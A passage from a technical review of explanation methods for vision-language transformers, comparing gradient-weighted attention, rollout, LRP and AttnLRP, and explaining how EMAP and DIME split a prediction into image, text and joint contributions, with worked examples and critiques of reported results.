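| Partial LRP | 52.82 | 60.90 | 24.22 | 45.15 | 19.64 | 50.49 |
| Raw attention | 54.17 | 61.34 | 32.56 | 38.32 | 23.99 | 45.55 |
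| Rollout | 57.23 | 58.64 | 39.29 | 32.05 | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Grad-CAM | 59.21 | 60.08 | 34.14 | 37.99 | 34.06 | 41.52 |

The two gradient-weighted methods did best in nearly every column. Their lead over rollout was very large for LXMERT's words. Rollout's area was smaller when the lowest-scoring words were removed first than when the highest-scoring words were, so it ranked the words roughly backwards. On VisualBERT, the 2021 method was again about level with its predecessor, except on some tests with words, where it was clearly ahead.

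The gaps for LXMERT's objects are much smaller, partly because the question alone is often enough for a correct answer. Chefer and colleagues also tried a variant that replaced each relevance map at every step instead of adding to it. Its areas were about 60.4 for objects and 41.7 for words, in both orders, as expected from a ranking without information. Compared with this baseline, Grad-CAM's ranking of the objects was almost uninformative, and the best method lowered the area by about 9 points.

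Grad-CAM was at a disadvantage, however, because Chefer and colleagues applied it only to the last attention layer. They explain in their 2020 paper that a transformer's final output is poorly suited to it, since the classifier uses only the classification token and the gradient for all other tokens is zero. Their result is therefore weak evidence about Grad-CAM at other layers. The name has also become ambiguous. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that some methods described as Grad-CAM-style multiply attention by its gradient entry by entry, whereas Grad-CAM itself computes one weight for each feature channel.

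In the DETR outline test described earlier, the 2020 method had an average precision of 7.2, compared with 0.1 for rollout and 13.1 for the 2021 method. But Chefer and colleagues lowered the overlap at which an outline counts as correct from 0.5 to 0.2 and left out small objects. With a stricter threshold, the 2021 method was two to three times better than chance, and the others were only slightly better. The 2020 method also had no rule for cross-attention, so they gave it a makeshift one that used only the last cross-attention map. The experiment is good evidence that cross-attention needs its own rules, but it measures plausibility, and the outlines were poor by the usual standard.

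Normalisation raised DETR's average precision from 11.7 to 13.1. It made little difference on LXMERT's objects, improving the area by 0.75 points in one order and worsening it by 0.5 in the other.

### Relevance propagation and its conservation rule

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 for image classifiers, starts with the logit as the total relevance and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time. Its conservation rule requires the total to stay the same in every layer:

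Σ_i R_i (lower layer) = Σ_j R_j (upper layer)

Completeness makes the same demand of the input scores only. In a linear layer, each input gets a share of a neuron's relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (x_i · w_ij / Σ_k x_k · w_kj) · R_j

If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 8, they get 6 and 2.

According to the 2020 paper, this rule has problems in two parts of a transformer. One is the residual connection, where large numbers may cancel. If a token's old content is 100 and the attention step adds −99, the sum is 1, and the rule splits a relevance of 1 into 100 and −99. These add up to the right total, but each is much larger than the relevance being split. The other is any product of two computed quantities, such as attention weights and values. For the joint term 3vt in the small model, multiplying each factor by its slope gives 3 to v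 and 3 to t, for a total of 6, which is twice the term's value.

Chefer and colleagues rescaled the two parts of each sum or product so that neither part's total is negative and the two totals add up to the right amount. In the residual example, both parts come out at about 0.5, although the second lowered the sum.

The 2021 method leaves out LRP, which its developers had used a year earlier but came to consider unnecessary. Putting LRP back reduced the area under LXMERT's accuracy curve from 63.24 to 62.41 when the lowest-scoring objects were removed first, and left it at 51.10 when the highest-scoring objects were removed first. The changes for words were smaller. LRP also needed custom code for every type of layer, while the 2021 method needs only the attention weights and their gradients. These are good reasons to drop LRP from the earlier method, which used only LRP's scores for the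 attention weights and multiplied them by gradients. The results are weaker evidence about LRP as an attribution method on its own.

The 2020 paper tested LRP by itself on ViT, using a rule that assumes activations are never negative. The areas were 41.94 and 43.49 in the two orders, so the ranking contained almost no information. This left open whether better rules would help.

### Freezing the attention weights

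Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, traced the problem to two components. They treated gradient times input as a simple form of LRP and checked where the total changes. It changes in the attention heads, because the weights depend on the same tokens as the content they multiply. It also changes in layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation. There the total relevance of the inputs is

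Σ R(x) = (1 − Var[x] / (ε + Var[x])) · Σ R(y)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.000001, about a millionth of the relevance gets through. Gradient times input, summed over all inputs, measures what happens when they all grow in proportion, and normalisation cancels exactly that kind of change.

Their remedy is to treat the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants during the backward pass, then compute gradient times input. This takes a few lines of code and restores conservation in both the attention and normalisation steps.

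The drawback of freezing the attention weights is that the queries and keys get no relevance. When LXMERT reads "What is the table made of?", the question may matter mainly because it directs attention to the tabletop. With frozen weights, the relevance for what the model finds there goes to the tabletop's value vector, and the question gets none for directing attention to it. If t in the small model acts as a frozen weight, the image gets all of 3vt.

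### Why AttnLRP returned to LRP

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, wanted relevance to pass through the attention weights too. They also objected that the 2021 method can't show evidence against an answer, produces coarse maps and gives no scores to neurons outside the attention weights. Their rule for a product of N factors gives each factor an equal share,

R_i = R / N

so 3vt contributes 1.5 to the image and 1.5 to the text. In the small model the scores are then 3.5 and 2.5, the same as with Integrated Gradients. For attention, the rule first divides the relevance of an output among the terms A_ji · V_ip that make it up, then splits each term's share equally between the weight and the value.

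The part that goes to the weights must next pass through the softmax. If x_i are the matching scores and s_i the resulting weights, the rule is

R_i (matching score) = x_i · (R_i (weight) − s_i · Σ_j R_j (weight))

The earlier matching scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the tabletop, bottle and wall gave weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose the tabletop's weight has a relevance of 1 and the other weights have none. The tabletop's matching score then gets a relevance of 2 × (1 − 0.67), or 0.67. The bottle's gets −0.24, because a better match with the bottle would lower the tabletop's weight. A better match with the wall would also lower it, but the wall's matching score gets 0 because the score itself is 0.

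These scores add up to about 0.43, so the rule loses more than half of the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues assign the rest to a hidden constant, since softmax returns equal positive weights even if all its inputs are zero. Older rules forced the total to match by giving relevance to inputs equal to zero, so the next backward step divided by zero or nearly zero. In one example, their relevances reached a magnitude of 10¹⁵, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4.

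To compare methods, Achtibat and colleagues removed input elements in both orders and measured the area between the two curves, so higher is better:

| Method | ViT, ImageNet | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Gradient-weighted attention (2021) | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Frozen attention weights | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Frozen weights with the γ-rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
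| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP came first in all three tests, but for different reasons. On ViT, nearly all of its advantage comes from the γ-rule, a variant of the linear rule that reduces noise by giving extra weight to positive contributions. Freezing the attention weights works almost as well when combined with this rule. The rule's strength has to be tuned for each vision model, which Achtibat and colleagues list as a limitation. On Llama 2, where they didn't use the γ-rule, the new treatment of attention seems to matter more. The gain over the 2021 method on Wikipedia is fairly modest. None of these models took both images and text, although *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) has since applied the AttnLRP rules to models that do.

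LRP has also become easier to implement since 2021, when the coding it required was a drawback. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that the softmax rule is gradient times input, and that one can run AttnLRP by changing the backward pass of a few non-linear operations. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines rules for basic tensor operations instead of whole layers, so a new architecture built from operations already covered needs no new rules.

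### The same function, different scores

Splitting a product's relevance equally between its two factors has its own problem, because each input's share then depends on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If a network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 receives 12 and the other two inputs receive 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 receives 12 and the others receive 6 each. The function is the same, but the most important input changes from 4 to 2. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero would give each input 8 in both networks.

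You et al. found similar differences in small networks with linear attention, where grouping the matrix products either way gives the same output. Standard attention has a softmax between the two products, which prevents that regrouping, so it is unclear how much the problem affects ordinary vision-language models.

For BERT on film reviews, LRP scores computed with frozen attention weights agreed with occlusion scores better than AttnLRP scores did, especially when the weights were frozen in the middle and late layers. The suspected cause is AttnLRP's softmax rule, which uses the slope at the current matching scores. That slope may be a bad guide to what happens when a token is removed.

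But AttnLRP does better on deletion and insertion tests, so the two kinds of evidence conflict. Occlusion removes one token at a time and misses evidence that other tokens duplicate, while deletion tests remove many tokens together. In the multiplication example, occlusion gives each input the full 24, so its scores can't be shares of the output either. Which rule to choose therefore depends partly on whether one wants to predict the effect of removing one word or a large part of the input.

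### Why not keep the negatives?

The 2020 paper gives little justification for dropping negative products beyond remarking that the positive ones resemble positive relevance. The 2021 paper follows it, as do later methods for models that write text, including *GLIMPSE* (2025) and *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025). The practical reason is that the maps look better. In *DEX-AR* (2026), dropping negative gradients raised overlap with the target region from 24.54 to 33.05 on LLaVA, but by only 0.65 points on PaliGemma and 2 points on Florence-2. This overlap measures how plausible a map looks, and a patch that counts against the answer may well lie inside the target.

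*Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (Cui, Fan and Chen, 2026) compared positive, signed and absolute gradients on ViT. In pictures with two kinds of animal, the signed maps marked the chosen animal as positive and the other as negative, while the positive-only maps often assigned some relevance to both. Absolute gradients couldn't separate the classes. In pictures with a single object, however, the signed maps were poor and sometimes missed most of the object.

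Their explanation is that all 1,000 classes draw on the same region when a picture has only one object, so the gradient of a single logit has no clear alternative to contrast it with. The maps improved when they were computed for the difference between two logits, divided by the first. This fits the softmax objection to explaining a single logit. The evidence is mostly example maps, so it doesn't establish that signed maps are more faithful, but it suggests that they looked bad partly because of the choice of output.

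### What the weighting leaves out

A gradient with respect to an attention weight is as local as one with respect to a pixel. Suppose a logit equals 10a, capped at 3, where a is the attention weight on the tabletop. At a = 0.6 the logit has reached its cap, so the gradient and the score are both 0. Miyanishi and Nguyen (2023), in *Causal Intersectionality and Dual Form of Gradient Descent for Multimodal Analysis*, use a version of Integrated Gradients for attention, due to Hao and colleagues, that scales the attention matrix up from zero:

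attr = A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂f(αA) / ∂A dα

In the example, the average slope is 5, and 0.6 × 5 gives the full 3. But at the intermediate points used to compute that average, the weights sum to less than 1, which never happens in a working attention head.

The ordinary gradient also does not account for that sum. Two patches with the same value vector are interchangeable, but if their attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1, one scores nine times as high as the other.

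The 2021 method accounts for feed-forward layers only through the gradient. Suppose a token contains information about both the tabletop and the bottle, and a feed-forward layer suppresses the bottle information before the next attention step. The gradient at that step reflects how useful the token is as a whole, but the relevance map still divides the token's relevance between the tabletop and the bottle in the same proportions as before the suppression. AttnLRP can account for the suppression because it propagates relevance through the feed-forward layer. The 2021 method also needs attention matrices to weight, and most layers of newer models such as Qwen3.5 don't compute any.

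Miyanishi and Nguyen average their attention scores separately for connections within the image, within the text and between the two. They apply this to hateful memes, in which a picture and a caption may each be harmless alone, and report that the separate averages track the effect of combining picture and caption better than a single average does. But attention between modalities doesn't always reflect a multimodal interaction. LXMERT's classification token belongs to the text stream, so all image information must pass between modalities to reach it, including evidence that would favour "glass" whatever the question was. In the small model, both 2v and 3vt would appear in the text-to-image map, and the map alone wouldn't distinguish them.

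## How can a prediction be split into image, text and joint contributions?

One can test whether the tabletop supports "glass" with any question or only with this one by keeping the photograph and changing the question. The contribution comes from the image alone if the tabletop adds the same amount to the logit with every question. If the amount varies, some of it comes from image and text together.

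Two related methods do this systematically by pairing images with questions written for other images. EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive function projection) measures how much a model's accuracy on a dataset depends on combining the modalities. DIME (disentangled multimodal explanations) applies the same arithmetic to single predictions, then looks for the patches and words responsible. Both methods need only the model's logits, so they also work on networks without attention matrices.

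### The closest sum of an image function and a text function

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call a model multimodally additive if its output is a function of the image plus a function of the text:

f(v,t) = f_V(v) + f_T(t)

An additive model gives each image a fixed score towards each answer, regardless of the text. A linear model on concatenated image and text features is additive. LXMERT can represent much more than additive functions, but it may not have learned to. The usual check is to train a simpler model and see whether it scores lower, but separately trained models can differ for many other reasons, including their random starting weights. Hessel and Lee instead keep the trained model and compute the additive function closest to it.

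EMAP takes N image-text pairs, usually from the test data, and runs the model on all N² combinations of their images and texts. Most of these are mismatched. For pair i, the additive output is

f̂(v_i, t_i) = (1/N) Σ_j f(v_i, t_j) + (1/N) Σ_j f(v_j, t_i) − (1/N²) Σ_j Σ_k f(v_j, t_k)

The formula adds the image's average output over all texts to the text's average output over all images. Both averages include the general level of the outputs, so the formula subtracts the grand mean once. (One equation in the paper prints a plus sign there, but the algorithm and the proof subtract.)

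Hessel and Lee give a small example with three pairs and a single logit, where a positive value means "yes":

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | −1.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.40 |
| Text 2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.63 |
| Text 3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| Mean | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

For the second pair, the additive output is 1.63 + 1.07 − 0.60 = 2.1. The model's output is 3.0, so the remaining 0.9 depends on this text appearing with this image. The other two pairs change from −1.3 to −0.8 and from 0.7 to 0.5. All three keep their sign, so the additive version makes the same predictions as the model.

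Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive function has a smaller squared error over the N² cells. The error is convex in the values assigned to each image and each text, and setting its derivatives to zero gives the means above. The resulting sum is unique, but its two parts are not, because adding a constant to the image function and subtracting it from the text function leaves the sum unchanged.

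### What accuracy remains without joint effects

As a first check, Hessel and Lee built a task that requires both modalities. They drew pairs of random vectors, labeled each pair by whether its dot product was positive, and projected the two vectors to different sizes to serve as the "image" and the "text". A small neural network got 99.0% right, and its EMAP version got 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

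For LXMERT, they repeatedly drew 500 questions from VQA and from GQA, another collection of questions about photographs. The average accuracies were:

| | LXMERT | EMAP version | Most common answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | 70.3% | 40.5% | 23.4% |
| GQA | 60.3% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

A large part of LXMERT's accuracy on these datasets therefore depends on joint effects. The datasets' designers had balanced them so that the question alone is a poor guide to the answer. The 40.5% is close to the 44.3% that the question-only system described earlier scored on VQA. Adding an image's fixed points to a question's fixed points seems to help little when the same photograph can come with many different questions.

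The results were very different for seven tasks that nobody had balanced, such as predicting the sentiment of a tweet or the popularity of a Reddit post. On six of them, the scores of the best model and its EMAP version differed by at most 0.4 points. On one Twitter sentiment task, a linear model scored 76.1% and a model able to combine image and text features scored 80.9%. The EMAP version of the second model scored 80.7%, so almost all of the gain must have come from better use of the image and the text separately.

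The exception was a task about how a tweet's picture relates to its text, where the weighted F1 score, a measure of classification performance, fell from 53.4 to 51.0. Even there, removing the joint effects with EMAP left 85.5% of LXMERT's labels unchanged, while only 75.5% stayed the same when Hessel and Lee retrained LXMERT with a different random seed.

A model can have joint effects even if EMAP leaves its accuracy unchanged. Suppose a model outputs 1 if both the image evidence and the text evidence are present and 0 otherwise, and the four combinations are equally common. EMAP gives 0.75 when both are present, 0.25 when one is and −0.25 when neither is. With a decision threshold of 0.5, every decision stays the same, even though the model's output is just the product of the two inputs.

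Hessel and Lee show that an additive model can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible yes-no functions of one image feature and one text feature. The exceptions are "exactly one is present" and "both or neither is present". With three features in each modality, an additive model could not perfectly fit any of more than 5 million randomly drawn logical functions. Joint effects that don't change the model's decisions are therefore most likely in very simple tasks, and detecting them requires looking at the logits.

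EMAP can also find individual cases in which removing the joint effects changes the predicted label. One was a tweet with a photograph of a dog with eyebrows. Hessel and Lee suggest that the eyebrows may be hard to identify without the caption. But a prediction can depend on joint effects and still keep its label when they are removed, and EMAP does not show which part of the picture a joint effect comes from.

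### One logit in three parts

Lyu and colleagues designed DIME to explain such individual predictions. They write the logit of one answer as

f(v,t) = g₁(v) + g₂(t) + g₁₂(v,t)

where g₁ depends only on the image, g₂ only on the text, and g₁₂ on both. This alone doesn't settle the split, since one could set g₁ and g₂ to zero and put the whole logit into g₁₂. Lyu and colleagues therefore require g₁₂ to average to zero over all images for any fixed text, and over all texts for any fixed image:

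E_v[g₁₂(v,t)] = 0 for every t

E_t[g₁₂(v,t)] = 0 for every v

E_v is the mean over images and E_t is the mean over texts. If an image raises the logit by 2 on average over all texts, that 2 must go into g₁, because leaving it in g₁₂ would break the second condition.

These conditions are enough to calculate the parts. Averaging the logit over texts, over images and over both gives

E_t[f(v,t)] = g₁(v) + E[g₂]

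E_v[f(v,t)] = E[g₁] + g₂(t)

E_v,t[f(v,t)] = E[g₁] + E[g₂]

since g₁₂ vanishes each time. Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third removes the constants E[g₁] and E[g₂]. The unimodal contribution, UC, and the multimodal interaction, MI, are then

UC(v,t) = E_t[f(v,t)] + E_v[f(v,t)] − E_v,t[f(v,t)] = g₁(v) + g₂(t)

MI(v,t) = f(v,t) − UC(v,t) = g₁₂(v,t)

The last of the three means has to cover all combinations of images and texts, including mismatched ones. If it covered only the pairs that occur in the data, g₁₂ might not average to zero, in which case it would not drop out.

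Nobody can average over all possible images and questions, so Lyu and colleagues draw a sample of N cases that includes the one they want to explain. For case i in the sample, the three means are

E_t[f] ≈ (1/N) Σ_j f(v_i, t_j)

E_v[f] ≈ (1/N) Σ_j f(v_j, t_i)

E_v,t[f] ≈ (1/N²) Σ_j Σ_k f(v_j, t_k)

The paper's equations omit the factors 1/N and 1/N², though its algorithm does take averages. Without these factors, the sums would grow with the sample size and the split would be meaningless.

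With the factors included, DIME's unimodal part equals the number EMAP computes. DIME also keeps the remainder as a separate quantity and traces both parts back to patches and words.

### The split in the small model

In the small model f(v,t) = 2v + t + 3vt, suppose the image evidence is present in half of the images and the text evidence in half of the questions. With the image evidence present, the logit is 2 or 6 depending on the question, so its mean over questions is 4. With the text evidence present, the logit is 1 or 6, so its mean over images is 3.5. The grand mean of 0, 2, 1 and 6 is 2.25. For the case in which both are present,

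UC(1,1) = 4 + 3.5 − 2.25 = 5.25

MI(1,1) = 6 − 5.25 = 0.75

The other combinations work in the same way:

| Image evidence v | Text evidence t | Logit | Unimodal part | Joint part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.75 | −0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 5.25 | 0.75 |

The joint part averages to zero over either input, as required. It may seem surprising that it is only 0.75 at (1,1), when the formula for f has a joint term worth 3. The reason is that the image evidence adds 2 to the logit without the text evidence and 5 with it, or 3.5 on average, and DIME counts this average as the image's own contribution. Likewise, the text evidence adds 1 or 4, which averages 2.5. The unimodal part is 3.5v + 2.5t − 0.75, and the joint part is

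3(v − ½)(t − ½)

The joint part therefore measures how far this combination departs from what the image and the question usually contribute, so it would change with a different mix of images or questions. It is not the amount of the logit that would disappear if the model could not combine them. The joint part is 0.75 even at (0,0), where the model has no evidence and outputs 0, and that value is hard to interpret except as a departure from the usual contributions.

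The slopes of 3.5 and 2.5 equal the Integrated Gradients scores with a reference of (0,0). Integrated Gradients could not distinguish the small model from 3.5v + 2.5t, which has no joint term. DIME can distinguish them because the joint part of 3.5v + 2.5t is zero for every combination.

### From two numbers to four explanations

The split alone gives two numbers per answer, such as 5.25 and 0.75. To trace these numbers to particular patches and words, Lyu and colleagues use LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. LIME is also the general-purpose method that highlighted both the table and the bottle in the photograph of the glass table.

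LIME divides an image into regions of adjacent, similar pixels, or a text into words. It makes S copies of the input, switches a random set of regions or words off in each copy, and records the model's output for every copy. It then fits a linear model to the results,

output ≈ b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …

where z_k is 1 if element k is on and 0 if it is off. The coefficient b_k is that element's score. A positive score means that the element supports the answer, and a negative one means that it counts against it. *DIME*'s summary of the method omits one step that *Visualization and Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Network Predictions in Detecting Pneumonia* describes: copies that are more similar to the original input get more weight in the fit. The scores are therefore meant to hold near this one input and may not hold for others.

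DIME fits such a linear model to the unimodal part and to the joint part separately. Each time it changes only one modality and leaves the other as it was. This produces four explanations of a single answer:

- the image regions that matter to the unimodal part
- the words that matter to the unimodal part
- the image regions that matter to the joint part
- the words that matter to the joint part

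A slightly larger example shows how they differ from LIME on its own. Let a be 1 if the tabletop is visible, b be 1 if the bottle is visible and q be 1 if the question asks about the table, which half of the questions in the sample do. Suppose the logit for "glass" is a + b + 2aq, so both objects count with any question and the tabletop counts for more when the question is about it. With a large sample, the scores for the two objects are:

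| | Tabletop | Bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the table: whole logit | 3 | 1 |
| Question about the table: unimodal part | 2 | 1 |
| Question about the table: joint part | 1 | 0 |
| Another question: whole logit | 1 | 1 |
| Another question: unimodal part | 2 | 1 |
| Another question: joint part | −1 | 0 |

The unimodal scores are the same for both questions. The tabletop's joint score changes sign, because the tabletop contributes more than its average when the question is about the table and less when it isn't. The bottle's joint score is zero, because the bottle contributes the same amount whatever the question is.

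LXMERT's explanations for the photograph of the glass table follow this pattern. The unimodal image map covered the bottle, the wine glass and the table, and the joint image map covered only the table. Lyu and colleagues conclude that one can be certain that the model identified the table, and not the bottle, as the reason for "glass". That seems too strong. In the example above, the bottle adds 1 to the logit despite a joint score of zero. LXMERT's unimodal map also includes the bottle, and the unimodal and joint parts contribute to the same logit. The maps show that the question directed the model towards the table, but whether it would have answered "glass" without the bottle depends on the sizes of the unimodal and joint parts and how close the next-best answer was.

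### Storing the table of outputs

A naive implementation of DIME would need N² runs of the model to split one output, where N is the number of sampled cases, and LIME needs a split for each of its S perturbed copies. With N = 100 and S = 1,000, explaining one modality of one answer would take 10 million runs.

Lyu and colleagues avoid most of this computation by calculating the N-by-N table of logits once and storing it. If rows are images and columns are questions, altering the image of case i affects only row i. For each perturbed image, the algorithm therefore runs the model with all N questions, puts the results in row i of a copy of the table, and recomputes the means. It handles a perturbed question the same way, using a column. This takes N² runs at the start, then S × N runs for each case and modality. In the example, that is 10,000 runs once and 100,000 for each modality of each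 answer, about a hundredth of the runs the naive method needs. The stored table can be reused for all 100 cases, and one set of runs provides both the unimodal and the joint explanation.

### A test with known contributions

Lyu and colleagues checked whether DIME recovers the right parts by testing it on a task where they knew the contributions. They generated pairs of vectors, each with ten random numbers, and added the sum of all 20 numbers to the dot product of the two vectors. The label was 1 if the result was positive and 0 if it was negative. Each number contributes its own value, which is unimodal, and its product with the corresponding number in the other vector, which is joint. They trained a small network on this task to 97.3% accuracy and used DIME to explain its outputs for 1,000 test cases.

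For the first vector, the average correlations between the scores and the known contributions were:

| Known contribution | DIME, unimodal part | DIME, joint part | LIME alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers themselves | 0.982 | 0.027 | 0.700 |
| Their products with the other vector | −0.001 | 0.960 | 0.627 |

The results for the second vector were similar. DIME separated the contributions well, with 0.979 and 0.947 for its two parts, compared with 0.675 and 0.654 for LIME.

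LIME's figures are lower, but it seems to have explained the network's whole output fairly well, which is all it is designed to do. A number's total contribution is its own value plus the product. In these data the two have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so a perfect explanation of the total would have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each part. LIME's correlations are close to that.

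The task also suits DIME's definition unusually well. The random numbers average zero, so the dot product also averages zero when one vector is fixed and the other varies, and DIME assigns all of it to the joint part. In the small model, where v and t average ½, DIME counted most of the 3vt as unimodal. The experiment is good evidence that the computation works with a sample in place of exact averages, but not that the joint part will match what people mean by a model combining an image with a question.

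### Swapping the question

For real images nobody knows the true contributions, so Lyu and colleagues tested for a property that a correct split should have. For 100 randomly chosen VQA questions, they explained LXMERT's logit for the correct answer, then replaced each question with another about the same image and explained the logit of that same answer again. They did the same for MDETR, a model that answers 99.7% of questions correctly on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. The cosine distance between the explanations before and after the swap is 0 if they have the same pattern and 1 if they are unrelated:

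| | Unimodal image explanation | Joint image explanation |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT on VQA | 0.001 | 0.808 |
| MDETR on CLEVR | 0.005 | 0.295 |

The near-zero distances follow almost automatically from the definition. Only one of the three means in the unimodal part varies much with the image being perturbed. It is that image's average over all the sampled questions, and swapping one question hardly changes it. The result confirms that the sampling works as intended, but any model would have produced it, including one that used images badly.

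The distances for the joint part depend on the model, so they are more informative. They indicate that LXMERT combines the question with very different regions when the question changes. But part of the 0.808 may have other causes. LIME's scores vary somewhat with the random copies it draws, and explaining the same question twice would have measured this variation. Also, after the swap, the logit often belongs to an answer that makes no sense for the new question, such as "glass" for "How many people are there?", so one would expect the joint explanation to change.

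Lyu and colleagues also compared the sizes of the scores for MDETR on 100 CLEVR questions, which are designed to require both the picture and the text. They averaged the five largest absolute scores in each explanation. In the joint part, this average was 3.81 for words and 1.63 for image regions. The joint image scores were more than four times as large as the unimodal ones, while the unimodal word scores were about 60% of the joint ones. Lyu and colleagues attribute the smaller gap for words to the fact that one can tell from a CLEVR question alone whether the answer is a number, a property, or yes or no. Larger joint scores are expected in both cases, because a model that is almost always right on such questions must combine the modalities.

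### What people make of the explanations

In a further experiment, five people with some knowledge of machine learning judged whether each of 52 LXMERT answers to VQA questions came mainly from the text alone, the image alone or the two jointly, or from both unimodal and joint contributions. They did this first with ordinary LIME explanations and then with DIME's. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 2.23 to 3.77. Their agreement rose from 0.18 to 0.57 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance.

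The rise in agreement is the stronger result, since people can become more confident without becoming more accurate. But five people who read the same display tend to agree even if the display is wrong, and there was no correct answer to compare their judgements with. They also always saw the LIME explanation first, so some of the added confidence could come from looking at the case a second time. LIME doesn't separate unimodal from joint contributions, so it was bound to do badly on a question about that distinction.

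A better test is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do, because their predictions can be checked. Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *MULTIVIZ*, asked people to guess LXMERT's answers from explanations alone. Those who saw only the importance of each modality's parts guessed 55.0% correctly, and those who also saw interactions between the modalities guessed 65.0%. For a model that predicts film genres, the figures were 50.0% and 53.7%. Each condition had only three people, and the spread between them reached 13 points in the film task, so the evidence for a benefit is weak. It is also indirect evidence about DIME, because Liang and colleagues added their own method for finding interactions, which uses second-order gradients.

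DIME's explanations may be most useful for suggesting why a particular answer went wrong. Lyu and colleagues tried to sort LXMERT's answers by whether the joint image explanation covered everything in the picture needed to answer the question. Their table gives a total of 118 cases, but its three groups add up to 138, so the proportions are unreliable. The individual cases are still informative. In one, the joint explanation covered the right object, a bat, but LXMERT answered "glove" because the question's wording alone favoured that answer. In another, LXMERT correctly answered a question about a dog's paws, so an accuracy test would have counted it as a success, but the joint explanation covered a nearby cat that was also white.

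A third case involved a silver fire hydrant with a red tip. LXMERT failed to answer "silver and red", and the red area had a negative score in the joint explanation for that answer. Lyu and colleagues infer that the model did not treat the red tip as part of the hydrant. The score shows only that the red area contributed less to the logit for "silver and red" with this question than it does on average over other questions. This could also happen if the model recognised the tip as part of the hydrant but had learned to prefer answers with a single colour. Painting the tip silver, or moving the red area away from the hydrant, and rerunning the model would help to decide between the two explanations.

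## What does the split depend on, and when does it fail?

How DIME splits a logit depends on which images and questions are in the sample. In the small model f(v,t) = 2v + t + 3vt, suppose the image evidence is present in a share p of the images and the text evidence in the same share of the questions. On average, the image evidence then adds 2 + 3p to the logit and the text evidence adds 1 + 3p. DIME counts these averages as unimodal, which leaves a joint part of

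MI(v,t) = 3(v − p)(t − p)

For the case with both kinds of evidence present, this equals 3(1 − p)²:

| Share p | Logit | Unimodal part | Joint part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 3.57 | 2.43 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 5.97 | 0.03 |

All three rows use the same model, photograph and question. If most of the sampled photographs show glass tables and most of the questions are about materials, DIME finds almost no interaction, because this combination is typical of the sample. As p approaches 0, the joint part approaches 3, the coefficient in the formula. The sample therefore plays the same role as the reference input in Integrated Gradients, and a joint score means little unless the reader knows which sample it came from.

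The split also depends on the number of cases, because Lyu and colleagues include the case they want to explain in its own sample. If the other nine cases in a sample of ten have neither kind of evidence, p is 0.1 and the joint part is 2.43. With 99 such cases instead of nine, the joint part is 2.94.

### Questions about things that are not in the picture

With 100 sampled cases, DIME runs the model on 10,000 pairs of a photograph and a question, and in 9,900 of them the question is about a different photograph. The model may have to answer "What is the table made of?" about a beach. Each question in VQA is about the photograph it comes with, so training on VQA doesn't teach a model what to answer when the two don't match.

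The split can depend entirely on these mismatched pairs. Suppose the image evidence and the text evidence in real data are either both present or both absent, equally often. The small model f and g(v,t) = 3v + 3t both output 6 when the evidence is present and 0 when it is absent. No test on real pairs could distinguish them, but DIME's joint part at (1,1) is 0.75 for f and 0 for g.

This difference is real, since only f combines its inputs. But if f and g agree on every pair in the training data, that data can't determine which one the network learns. A joint part can therefore reflect an accident of training that never affects the model's answers in normal use.

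### Cost, LIME and missing logits

With a third modality, such as sound, filling DIME's table of outputs would take N³ model runs instead of N², which is a million runs for 100 cases. DIME would also have to display four interactions, one for each pair of modalities and one for all three together.

DIME's maps also depend on LIME's settings. Parcalabescu and Frank warn that LIME can give very different results depending on how large a neighbourhood of the input it covers. For example, suppose the output is 1 if the tabletop or the bottle is visible, and 0 if neither is. If each object is visible in half of the altered copies, LIME gives each a score of 0.5. If LIME weights copies close to the original more heavily, so that each object is visible in 90% of the copies by weight, the scores fall to 0.1.

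The split also requires a continuous score for every answer. Lyu and colleagues tried DIME on a neural-symbolic model that returns only one answer, without scores. They gave the chosen answer a logit of 1 and all others −1, but altering the input often left the answer, and therefore the logits, unchanged. LIME then had no variation to fit. A commercial model that returns only text would pose the same problem.

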